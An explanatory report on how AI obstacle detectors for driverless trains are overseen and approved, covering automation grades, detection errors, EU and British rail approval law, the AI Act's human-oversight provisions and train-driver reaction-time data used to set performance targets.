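# Human oversight of AI in driverless trains and other automated transport

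## Driverless trains, detection AI and the people who check it

A driverless train starts, runs and stops with nobody at the controls. Some metros have worked this way for decades. One major reason ordinary railways still have drivers is that someone has to notice when a person, a deer or a fallen tree is on the track. Running these railways without drivers requires a detector, a system of sensors and software that finds people and obstacles ahead of the vehicle. Many detectors now in development use machine learning, in which the software learns to recognize a person, for example, from a large collection of images instead of following rules written by an engineer.

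Nobody can tell just by reading the code of detection software why it found one person and overlooked another. People therefore check the software from the outside before it is installed in a train, while authorities are deciding whether to approve it, and once it is running. This work is usually called "human oversight" and includes several quite different jobs.

### Grades of automation

Railway engineers use the grade of automation (GoA) to rate how much of a train's operation is automatic. The table is based on *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS of a project on AI-based obstacle detection for regional trains.

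| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, on sight, without automation | Driver |
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic help in a few situations such as braking | Driver |
| GoA2 | The system, from start to stop; the driver initiates departure and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA3 | The system | An attendant, who works the doors and can take over the driving |
| GoA4 | The system | None needed; a control centre can intervene |

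At GoA2 a driver watches the track, but from GoA3 upwards nobody in the cab has that job. *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026) describes a typical GoA2 arrangement on a 13-kilometre line: the driver authorises departure, the control system manages the speed and the stop at the next station, and the driver watches the journey and can intervene. Even GoA2 is uncommon outside metros. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, counts only "a few railway projects" that have reached it.

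Metros avoided this problem by keeping everything else off the line. The trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or between fences, and many stations have platform-edge doors that open only when a train is behind them. The signalling tracks every train, and nothing else should be on the track. Fully automated urban lines with this or similar separation are still opening. Xinhua's *China's mountainous Chongqing debuts driverless urban rail express line* (2026) reports one that started service on 12 November 2026. The United States is an outlier. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that almost every US transit system still requires an operator on board, although Honolulu has a fully automated line and Washington and Los Angeles are planning for one.

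McMurray also quotes Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a think tank that has campaigned for transit automation. Feigenbaum argues that a road vehicle should be much harder to automate than a fixed-rail system because it faces so many obstacles. This is a fair point about subways, but it doesn't apply to open lines, where people, animals and vehicles can reach the track. Trains on these lines do meet obstacles, and although rails remove the need to steer, they also prevent a train from swerving.

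### Why the distance matters

A car driver who spots a child in the road can brake and swerve, but a train can only warn and slow down. It also brakes less effectively, because a steel wheel grips a steel rail far less than a rubber tyre grips asphalt. The stopping distance from speed *v* with a steady deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, so four times the speed means sixteen times the distance. At 1 metre per second squared, a round figure for firm braking, a train needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) and about 990 metres from 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second). Every second before the brakes take effect adds another 11 metres at the lower speed and 44 at the higher.

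A human driver at 160 km/h often cannot see a kilometre of track. Railways accept this because signalling keeps trains apart, so the driver does not have to spot the train in front in time. The detector is likewise there to find what the signalling does not record, mostly people, animals and objects that have fallen onto the line.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a man is walking along the track 150 metres ahead of an empty train that is leaving its depot at 40 km/h. A camera on the front of the train records an image of him as a grid of coloured points, without distances. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a cloud of points in space, some of them on the man's back. Radar does something similar with radio waves.

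In a learned detector, the image or point cloud then goes into a neural network, a long series of calculations whose parameters training has adjusted until the output matches the labels people gave to example images. For each object, the network typically returns a box, a class such as "person" and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If the man scores 0.62, his box passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7. Once his box is discarded, no later step will recover it unless another sensor detects him. The score is not necessarily the probability that the detection is correct.

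Once the software has found the man, it has to work out whether he is inside the train's profile, the space the train sweeps as it passes. He might be standing on a platform or beside the next track, in which case the train may not need to brake. The software combines his position with the train's own location and a digital map of the track. The map helps on curves, where the space straight ahead of the train is often not track, and it helps the software rule out masts and signals that belong where they are. But if the map or the train's location is wrong, the network can find the man correctly and the train can still carry on towards him.

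Last comes the reaction. AutomatedTrain, a German research project that showed its results in September 2026, has published its rules for this in some detail. Its engineers divided the space ahead into zones with a fixed reaction for each:

- For anything in the train's path but still beyond the emergency-braking distance, the train sounds its horn and applies the ordinary service brake.
- Inside the emergency-braking distance it sounds the horn and makes an emergency stop.
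- A person beside the track who is moving towards it triggers the horn and the service brake.
- A trespasser further off triggers only a message to the control centre.

The man at 150 metres therefore hears the horn first. If he stays where he is and the train comes too close, it makes an emergency stop. A person in the control centre then decides whether the train can restart, because, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), an account from Deutsche Bahn's digital-railway programme, human assessment still gets traffic moving again faster and more reliably than the technical system would. One practical reason for this rule is that the obstacle may be lying under the coupling, where the sensors cannot detect it.

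According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the AutomatedTrain project planned no safety-relevant functions based on AI or machine learning, given current standards. The system reacts in the same way to every object on the track without classifying it, which also simplifies approval. This is workable at 40 km/h but harder at higher speeds, where the system must detect objects from farther away and an emergency stop for something harmless is more disruptive. The project fitted colour and infrared cameras partly to prepare for faster running and for recognising types of object. Other projects have worked directly on learned detectors, including safe.trAIn and the depot project in Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*.

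### Misses and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it fails to report a person or obstacle that is present, and a false alarm, when it reports one that is not there.

If the detector misses a person or an obstacle, someone can die, and a large obstacle can also wreck the train. Misses are hard to discover because the detector doesn't log what it overlooks. They are found only through an independent source, such as another sensor, someone who has reviewed the footage, or a driver in the cab. False alarms are easier to spot because the train brakes unnecessarily. Standing passengers may fall, the trains behind have to wait, and under a rule like AutomatedTrain's, someone in the control centre must deal with every stop.

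False alarms matter so much because real obstacles are so rare. A detector that processes ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one image in a million would cause one needless stop about every 28 hours of running. For a fleet of 200 trains that each run 15 hours a day, that is about 108 stops a day. An operator could prevent most of them by raising the detection threshold, but the detector would then miss more real obstacles. Better sensors or more training data can reduce both kinds of error together.

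Claims from trials tend to cover false alarms but not missed obstacles. AŽD, a Czech signalling company, reports that its experimental railcar EDITA covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025 and stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare and a doe. Taken at face value, this is a good record on false alarms. But it doesn't show how many obstacles the detector missed, and 3,000 kilometres is a very short distance for testing how it handles events as rare as a person on the track. Stopping for the hare was not a false alarm, but few drivers would halt a train for one, so somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as an obstacle.

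### Who does the overseeing

The detector takes over a task from the driver, so it is natural to compare its performance with a driver's. That task involves more than spotting people and objects. A driver can tell a track worker who has stepped aside from a drunk person who has not noticed the train, and can get out to look around after stopping. During trials, a driver often stays on board as a safety driver, ready to brake.

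Long before that, an expert has set thresholds for the score that counts as a detection, the size of object the detector can ignore, and the width of the strip to watch beside the track. The engineers on AutomatedTrain found no rule or standard for which area to monitor or which obstacles to detect, so they derived their size categories from incident statistics and a standard on how trains must withstand collisions. Choices like these determine much of the balance between misses and false alarms, and few people outside a project see them being made.

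A reviewer judges the detector's results, or the evidence about it, before or during approval. This can mean looking at many images with the detector's boxes drawn in and rating how well it did. A reviewer who marks down untidy boxes is rating how neatly they are drawn rather than whether they are good enough for the decision to brake, since an untidy box can be adequate for that decision and a neat one can be in the wrong place.

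The independent assessor checks whether the developer's process and arguments are sound, rather than inspecting the images directly. For AutomatedTrain, the assessor was TÜV Süd, a German testing company. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's official handbook, links the assessment to the system architecture and requirements, within a framework that covered phases 1 to 5 of the railway standard EN 50126. Those phases run from the first concept to the division of requirements among subsystems, and come before the product is built and validated.

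Once trains run in service, a remote operator in a control centre supervises them, possibly several at a time, and can intervene. Sputnik's *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026) gives a figure of up to four trains per operator for the GoA4 tests in Moscow, though Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the claim is unverified. On AutomatedTrain, the control centre receives a message after an automatic stop with the train's position, the object and the reaction. An operator who works from such messages can clear up false alarms but can't respond when the system misses an object, because it then sends no message.

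### Where open-line running stands in late 2026

The AutomatedTrain project ran from July 2023 to September 2026. It had nine partners, was led by Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company and received about 42.6 million euros from the German economics ministry. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the partners presented it on 8 September 2026 at a rail facility in Berlin-Spandau. The train was a converted Mireo, a Siemens regional train. On a command from the control centre, it prepares itself for service, runs self-tests, travels from the siding to the platform, and later returns and parks.

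In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Marc Ludwig, who heads the company's rail infrastructure business, concludes that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". According to the handbook, the test took place in a protected environment, on track with the European Train Control System (ETCS), at a top speed of 40 km/h and with a safety driver on the train. The use case excludes passengers and level crossings. Ludwig's "open" is best read as describing the kind of railway the technology is meant for, since the test track was protected. Some press coverage dropped this distinction. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reported a first fully automated run in an open rail system "ohne Lokführer" (without a train driver). The train did drive itself, but the phrase is misleading because a safety driver was on board.

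The project set out to prove technical feasibility, and Siemens itself places approval for passenger service at a later stage. The second test train is a Class 430 Stuttgart suburban train with a Bosch detector. It is not authorised to run driverless on the national network, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). A qualified driver drives it conventionally while the detector records in the background without access to the brakes.

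The Mireo was not the first train to attempt such a trip. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, points to a 2023 Dutch trial in which a train built by CAF ran by itself, without passengers, over the few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station. EDITA has gone further in that it carries the public, on a 24-kilometre rural line. But a driver rides along because, according to a second-hand summary in Ground News' *The first autonomous train that will carry passengers has departed from Kopidlno*, Czech law does not allow a train with no human involvement. CzechTrade's *Czechia launches Europe's first driverless passenger train* calls the train driverless in its title, but gives 2031 as the planned date for the first Czech connection that needs no driver.

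In February 2026 the Danish state railway DSB made the largest commitment so far, ordering 226 GoA4 trains for the Copenhagen suburban network for around three billion euros. DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026) describes the network as the world's largest open railway system with this grade of automation. Deliveries are to start in 2032, and RailwayNews' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) gives 2033 as the target for full driverless operation.

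## The approval procedure and what the law asks of human oversight

An authority has to approve DSB's new trains before they can carry passengers around Copenhagen without drivers. The EU has no separate procedure for driverless trains or for machine learning on trains. A detector goes through the same steps as other safety equipment, and its developers have to work out how general railway rules apply to software trained on images.

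### From the directive to the risk assessment

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, describe the route for European main lines. Both work at a research centre within the German Federal Railway Authority, although the paper is not an official statement. On their reading, four pieces of EU law lead from the train to the detector:

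1. The Interoperability Directive (EU) 2016/797 governs which vehicles may run on the EU's railways. Under Article 21, a vehicle's subsystems must meet a list of essential requirements, work with each other and fit safely into the vehicle, and the vehicle must be compatible with the network.
2. Technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the detailed EU rules for each part of the railway, turn these conditions into concrete requirements, together with national rules.
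3. The detector would come under the TSI for control, command and signalling, Regulation (EU) 2023/1695. The directive assigns to that subsystem all on-board equipment that ensures safety and controls the movement of trains.
4. This TSI requires a risk assessment under Regulation (EU) 402/2013.

The definition that Tagiew and Balaji quote does not mention obstacle detection, so placing the detector under signalling is an interpretation. It is a natural one because the detector determines when the train brakes. Metros and trams are outside the directive and follow national rules.

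The directive and the TSI give developers little guidance on how good a detector has to be. That has to be determined in the risk assessment.

### Listing what can go wrong

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how a company must show that a change to the railway is safe enough. This company, called the proposer, can be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, a manufacturer or whoever applies for the authorisation.

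The proposer first defines the system's purpose, functions, boundaries and surroundings, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. For a detector, this definition includes the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of line, speed, weather and light in which it is meant to work. A team of experts then lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard, meaning any condition that could lead to an accident. For example, the detector might miss a person in the train's profile while the train could still stop, or an error in the digital map might place that person beside the track.

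Each hazard goes into a hazard record, which the operator or infrastructure manager must maintain once the trains are running. The experts may set aside hazards with a negligible risk, but they must record them and give reasons. For every other hazard, the proposer must show that the risk is acceptable. The safety measures the proposer relies on become requirements, and it must demonstrate that the system meets them. The proposer also assesses any new hazard that turns up during this process.

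Where no TSI requires the assessment, it is compulsory only for "significant" changes, and the proposer decides by expert judgement whether a change is significant. The criteria are the worst credible consequence of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how hard it would be to monitor or undo, and the combined effect of recent changes that the proposer judged not significant. Introducing a learned detector for the first time would plainly be significant. It is harder to judge a later change in which the supplier retrains the network on new images, because the change may look small and still alter which people the detector misses. If the proposer judges it not significant, the regulation requires only documents that justify the decision.

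### Three ways to accept a risk

The regulation gives the proposer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and the proposer may use different ones for different hazards.

A **code of practice** is a written set of rules that controls a hazard if people apply it correctly. When a suitable code covers the hazard, the proposer follows it and does not have to analyse the risk further. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry. If it is not widely recognised, the proposer must justify its use, and the assessment body, the independent organisation that checks the risk assessment, must find it acceptable. Codes of practice work for much of the equipment around a detector, such as its power supply or its connection to the brakes. They do not yet work for obstacles the detector misses. AutomatedTrain's engineers found no rule or standard even for which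 obstacles a detector should find.

**Comparison with a reference system.** The proposer compares the new system with one that has already proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The two must have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. There is not yet an approved detector with years of service on open lines to compare against, so Tagiew and Balaji argue for using the human driver as the reference system. They report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A detector that also uses lidar or radar differs from the reference, so its proposer must show at least the same level of safety by comparing it with another reference system or by using one of the other two methods.

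**Explicit risk estimation.** If neither of these covers a hazard, the proposer has to estimate the risk itself, in numbers, in words or both. For failures of electronic systems, the regulation sets two targets for the hazard rate:

| Accident to which the failure could directly lead | Target per operating hour | For 200 trains running 15 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: typically affects very few people and kills at least one | At most 10⁻⁷ | One failure in about 9 years |
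| Catastrophic: typically affects many people and kills several | At most 10⁻⁹ | One failure in about 900 years |

A train that hits a person on the track usually harms only that person, which points to the first target. A train that hits a fallen rock at speed may derail, which points to the second. The proposer has to choose the target based on the most credible unsafe consequence. A failure leads "directly" to an accident if no additional failure has to occur. A proposer might argue that a missed detection is harmless unless someone is on the track, but it is doubtful that a trespasser counts as an additional failure. If the failure does not lead directly to the accident, the regulation allows a less demanding target, provided that barriers outside the system, such as a fence, keep the level of safety the same.

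The proposer may also use a less demanding target if it can show that this maintains the country's existing level of safety. This option could matter a good deal for detectors, because the existing level of safety depends on drivers, who also overlook things. A country can also ask for a stricter target through a national rule.

In principle, a proposer can always use explicit estimation for a learned detector, but two conditions make it difficult. The first is that small changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. One such assumption is how often people step onto the line, which varies greatly from place to place. The second condition concerns systematic failures, which the regulation defines as failures that recur under particular inputs or conditions. A detector that overlooks crouching people in low sun would do so again in the same light, so its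 misses fit this definition well. For these failures, the proposer must both meet the numerical target and follow control processes defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards", which barely exist for machine learning on railways.

### What the railway standards leave open

Three European standards shape this work. EN 50126 sets out the safety work for each phase of a railway system's life, up to its removal. EN 50129 applies to signalling electronics and requires a safety case with evidence on quality management, safety management and the technical design. Under EN 50716, which covers software, developers must write down requirements, derive the design and code from them, and test the code against them, with more rigour where a failure would be more dangerous.

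Software standards of this kind assume that an engineer can identify the part of the program that carries out each requirement. A neural network has no such part for detecting a crouching person. A developer can apply the standard carefully to the program that runs the network and still learn little about which people the network will fail to detect.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), both of Siemens, report on this problem from the safe.trAIn project in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They find that EN 50126 does not yet address how to develop machine-learning models or show that they are safe. The only exception they name among existing standards is EN 50716, whose Annex C describes the challenges of AI in abstract terms. This implies that EN 50129 does not cover these questions either. They call the link between machine learning and railway approval an unresolved problem, even though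 their employer has good reason to want it solved.

Zeller and Schnitzer's own approach adds a separate cycle for data and machine learning to the phases of EN 50126. At several points someone has to set a threshold, such as how well the detector must cope with fog. They acknowledge that it may be unclear how a particular AI weakness affects the safety of the whole train, so they leave such thresholds to expert judgement and recommend a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 does not remove the need for judgement either. It describes how to build a safety argument for AI but, as they point out, does not specify the safety requirements that the AI must fulfil.

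### The assessment body and its limits

Under the regulation, an assessment body checks the proposer's work. Who does the checking matters because so much is left to judgement. The proposer normally appoints the body itself, as early as is appropriate.

The body must be independent, but it does not have to be a separate company. The European Commission's definition allows an "external or internal" person or organisation, so a department of the proposer can qualify. As a safeguard, the body must be accredited or officially recognised under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, which sets rules on independence and competence. Some of the criteria may be relaxed if other countries will not need to recognise the result, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality. A national safety authority can also take on the role if it keeps this work demonstrably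 separate from its other functions.

The assessors must know risk management, quality management and the parts of the railway that the change affects. The regulation was written before learned detectors were a practical prospect and does not mention machine learning, but a sensible reading of "all relevant competences" would include it.

The assessors start with the proposer's documents, then examine how the proposer managed safety and quality during design and implementation. They do not have to run the detector themselves. They can challenge a decision to set a hazard aside, the method for showing that the system meets its requirements, or the evidence itself. They record any breach of the regulation in a safety assessment report, with recommendations.

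They may not tell the proposer which of the three methods to use. They may not reopen another body's report on the same system if the new use has the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and equivalent criteria for accepting risk. A manufacturer that took a detector from Copenhagen to an Alpine line would have trouble showing that the conditions were the same.

The assessment body can refuse a code of practice that the railway industry does not widely recognise, and this is the only point at which it has something close to a veto. That could be important for AI, because a proposer that wants to rely on a car-industry document needs the body's consent. Otherwise the proposer decides "if and how" to act on the body's report, and must justify and document any disagreement. The proposer then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control, which does not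 cover hazards that nobody thought of.

The file also goes to a notified body, which certifies that equipment meets the TSIs, and then to the European Union Agency for Railways, which authorises the vehicle. Where the TSI requires the risk assessment, the notified body must accept the declaration unless it documents its doubts about the assumptions or results. If the vehicle will run in only one country, the applicant can apply to that country's national safety authority instead of the Agency.

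The regulation also bars a national authority from requesting additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This rule is sensible because national authorities could otherwise keep out foreign trains by repeating every test. It suits a learned detector less well, because the evidence of a substantial risk would be in the test footage and the record of misses, and most of that material belongs to the proposer.

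### How the AI Act reaches trains

None of these rules requires that a person be able to oversee the detector in service. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains such a requirement, but it does not yet bind the maker of a train detector.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment. The amended text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A detector that keeps watch in place of the driver meets both parts of this definition.

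How the Act applies to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. Products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Section B lists laws for sectors with their own approval systems, including rail's Interoperability Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, keeps rail in Section B and changes that section only by adding machinery.

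The amended Article 2(2) applies only three parts of the Act to Section B products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112. Provisions on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Article 14, which covers human oversight, is not included, so human oversight has to come through Article 106. That article amends the Interoperability Directive to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes TSIs that concern AI safety components.

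"Take into account" leaves room for a weaker rule than the original. The Omnibus is more definite in its preamble, which expects the sectoral laws to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The current dates are:

- **27 July 2026:** the Omnibus entered into force, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Articles 102 to 110, including the amendment for rail, apply from the same day.
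- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in Annex I products. For trains, this brings the classification as high-risk but not the duties that normally come with it.
- **No date set:** a TSI with requirements for human oversight of AI.

Lawmakers could have set a deadline for rail, as they did for machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but also obliged the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. By then, the law could require human oversight of a self-driving warehouse truck but not of a driverless train.

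Article 60a may bring the requirements to railways sooner, at least in trials. It lets member states allow tests of high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, to check whether the systems conform to Articles 8 to 15. The developer and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan, and the state must notify the Commission of its framework before using it. Authorities that run public infrastructure must also help remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access. Member states do not have to offer these trials, but where they do, a developer could test a detector's human oversight on an open line before any TSI requires it.

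### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. How far they go depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

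- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Some of what the law asks suits railways well. A stationary train is usually safe, although not in a burning tunnel, and a remote operator can override a false alarm by letting the train continue. But if the system misses a person, there is no alarm to override, and the operator would have to spot the person on live video, decide and send a stop command. If this takes ten seconds, a train at 160 km/h travels about 440 metres before the brakes begin to act. An operator watching several trains may not see the person at all.

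For fast trains, then, a stop button is unlikely to prevent many individual accidents. Knowing the detector's limits may help more. An operator who knows that the detector performs poorly in fog can slow the trains or take them out of service before anyone is in danger. To do that, the operator needs figures from the provider on how often it misses something in fog, so this kind of oversight also depends on testing before approval.

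Article 14 covers oversight during use, so it does not apply to the people who do that testing. Their review of a detector's results falls under the risk assessment and the EN standards, which offer little guidance on reviewing a learned detector. The duty to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority is in Article 26. Under the Omnibus, rail law is expected to incorporate Articles 8 to 15, so a future TSI could reproduce them in full and still leave the staffing of control centres to existing railway rules.

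### Britain

The AI Act does not apply to trains in Britain. But Britain kept its own version of the European Commission's risk assessment regulation after leaving the EU, so a developer there still uses the three methods and works with an assessment body.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* announces a Safe AI Innovation Action Plan for Britain's railways and England's main roads. One of the first actions is to clarify the safety risks of AI and what the regulator expects of companies that use it. The regulator promised to do this by the end of September 2026, in a Digital Safety Strategy and a "Strategic Risk Chapter" on the health and safety risks of digital systems. Whether the chapter appeared on time is unconfirmed.

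The announcement does not mention obstacle detection or require human oversight. It does include a plan by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, to explore during 2026 how innovations could help it check, as part of its authorisations, that trains and infrastructure work together safely. If these innovations include AI tools, the officials who approve trains will themselves have to decide how far to trust an AI system's output.

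## Setting the performance target from human train drivers

Before anyone can test a detector, someone has to decide how far ahead it must report a person and how many people it may miss. EU law doesn't set these figures. Tagiew and Balaji propose basing them on the performance of human train drivers. They argue that the approval rules already allow a driver to serve as the reference system, and they have published measurements of how quickly drivers notice things on the track.

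### The driver as a reference system

Under the EU's risk assessment regulation, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must have similar functions, interfaces and working conditions to the new system. A driver on the same line easily meets the requirement for similar conditions, since the detector will face the same speeds, signals and weather. Tagiew and Balaji warn that driver measurements from another country may not meet it. To show safety in use, a proposer can point to the record of ordinary railways with drivers in the cab. The regulation also expects the reference system to qualify for approval, which is slightly awkward to apply to a person, because authorities license drivers and don't approve them as they do equipment.

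Most of the argument concerns the functions, which under point 2.4.2 of the regulation's Annex I must be "similar" to the driver's but need not be identical. Tagiew and Balaji see no need for the machine to reproduce everything a driver's mind does. The developer lists the driver's functions and shows how the technical system carries out those it takes over. The outputs are easy to match because the driver and the detector both operate the horn and the brakes. The inputs are harder to match, but if the detector relies on colour cameras, which count as similar to the eye, the developer can compare its performance with a driver's directly, function by function.

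Lidar and radar have no human counterpart, so a proposer who uses them cannot rely on this comparison alone. Somebody still has to measure how drivers perform, because the system must still be as safe as a driver. The rule is awkward for developers who rely on lidar, because they lose the simplest route to approval even though lidar supplies its own light and could well outperform a driver in the dark.

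### What to measure

Railway standards already use the human error probability, the share of attempts at a task on which a person fails. For obstacle detection, that is the driver's miss rate. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) cites a similar figure for signals, a rate of 1 in 43,000 for passenger-train drivers passing a signal at danger. The signalling can record that mistake, but nobody records it when a driver overlooks an obstacle that then moves off the track, such as a deer.

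Researchers therefore often use measures that don't require counting misses, and Tagiew and Balaji point out a weakness in each. The distance at which the driver notices an obstacle is easy to compare with a braking distance, but means little if the obstacle appears suddenly. The time left until the train reaches the obstacle depends heavily on the train's speed. Reaction time must be measured from a known starting moment, and it is hard to say when a fallen tree first came into view.

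They regard accident and incident records as the most realistic source, but railway operators seldom publish them. Simulators and field trials are less realistic, partly because obstacles appear far more often than in service. They consider the least realistic source to be error probabilities that experts work out on paper from an analysis of the task.

### Reaction times in the simulator

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), where Tagiew and Balaji work, funded a project called ATO-Sense to fill the gap with simulator experiments. DZSF's *Train Driver Performance Measurements in Simulator from ATO-Sense Project (ATOSenseData)* (2025) contains 711 measurements from qualified train drivers: 424 from 25 drivers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and 287 from 18 drivers at the Technical University of Berlin.

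The drivers ran simulated trains at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Occasionally a cube appeared about 800 metres ahead, on or near a straight and almost level track. Its edges measured 90 or 180 centimetres, roughly the heights of a child and an adult. Some cubes were the orange of a German railway safety jacket, and others were a brown with about half the contrast against the background. The researchers used cubes instead of human figures to avoid distressing the drivers. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube. They knew that the train would not hit it and that they did not need to brake.

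They drove under three arrangements: on sight, with no protection system and at no more than 40 km/h; with PZB, the German system that checks the train at fixed points along the line; and with ETCS, which displays the driver's instructions in the cab. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690 of the measurements. The reaction times below are for the 90-centimetre cube in the Berlin simulator. They are geometric means, which a few very slow reactions distort less than they would ordinary averages. The last column is the initial 800 metres minus the distance the train covered in the reaction time.

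| Speed and system | Orange cube | Brown cube | Distance left at the horn, brown cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, on sight | 9.9 s | 13.4 s | about 650 m |
| 40 km/h, PZB | 10.8 s | 11.1 s | about 680 m |
| 100 km/h, PZB | 5.6 s | 7.8 s | about 580 m |
| 100 km/h, ETCS | 4.9 s | 6.7 s | about 610 m |
| 160 km/h, ETCS | 4.6 s | 4.8 s | about 590 m |

Average reaction times across both simulators ranged from 1.14 to 15.73 seconds. Size had the largest effect, with drivers taking about four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest. Low contrast increased reaction times by 25 per cent. Drivers took more than twice as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, and reacted fastest at 160 km/h. Cogan and Milius (2024), in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, also found that size, contrast and speed affected reaction times. The effect of the protection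 system was unclear in both analyses.

The slow reactions at 40 km/h are less worrying than they look, because a train at that speed needs 72 seconds to cover 800 metres and its driver has little reason to search that far ahead. Even after 13 seconds, the cube was still about 650 metres away. A target set only in seconds would therefore be strictest at high speed and very lenient at 40 km/h, for reasons that have little to do with how well drivers see.

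The shortest times also need caution. All the averages below 2 seconds come from a condition at DLR in which the object appeared too large. A 180-centimetre object 800 metres away should fill about 7.7 arcminutes of the driver's view (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). It filled 7.56 arcminutes in the Berlin simulator but 13.43 at DLR, as a cube of about 3 metres would. The Berlin figures are therefore the better guide to what a driver would notice at that distance.

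The target also depends on whose reaction time is used. About a fifth of the variation that the test conditions didn't explain was between drivers, and the rest was within the same driver from one cube to the next. By the model's estimates, a driver one standard deviation slower than average takes nearly 50% longer to react. The regulation doesn't specify whether a detector should match the average driver or a good driver on a good day.

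The biggest gap in the data is the number of cubes that drivers never noticed. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives this number. The study's design allows a rough upper limit. Each Berlin driver should have met 17 cubes and each DLR driver 18, which makes 756 in all, but there are only 711 measurements. If every measurement is a genuine response, drivers missed at most 45 cubes, or 6 per cent. The true figure is probably much lower, because most of the missing measurements at DLR look like whole simulator runs that dropped out. But even if drivers had noticed all of 711 cubes, that would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than about 1 in 240. DZSF has also published the raw recordings, so other researchers can look for misses.

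The drivers also had an easier job than usual. They knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view, drove for only about half an hour at a time and had no calls from a dispatcher to answer. Cogan and colleagues expect slower reactions in service, where a driver may be hours into a shift and must also decide how to respond to the object. A target based on the simulator reaction times would therefore probably be stricter than what drivers achieve at work. However, the participants did not know the route, and drivers who do can react faster because they know where to look.

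### Distances and collisions on real track

Drivers appear less capable in field measurements. Tagiew and Balaji collected results from several countries, some of them more than twenty years old. In German field experiments, drivers noticed a person by day at a median distance of 240 metres, a car at 300 and a person in a safety jacket at 400. At night, the median distance was under 60 metres for all three.

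These distances are much shorter than those in the simulator, probably in part because of the size of the target. The driver sees more than 3 square metres of a 180-centimetre cube, several times the area of a standing person's outline. Other German field trials found median distances of 500 metres for a low-contrast rectangle of 2 square metres and 240 metres for one of 0.4 square metres.

The results also vary a good deal for a single target. In Russian experiments in clear conditions, drivers noticed an adult-sized figure at an average of 323 metres, but individual distances ranged from 147 to 600 metres. The average for a child-sized figure was 186 metres. Japanese accident statistics give median distances of 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks. The accident figures probably understate what drivers can do, because they leave out drivers who saw the obstacle early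 enough to stop.

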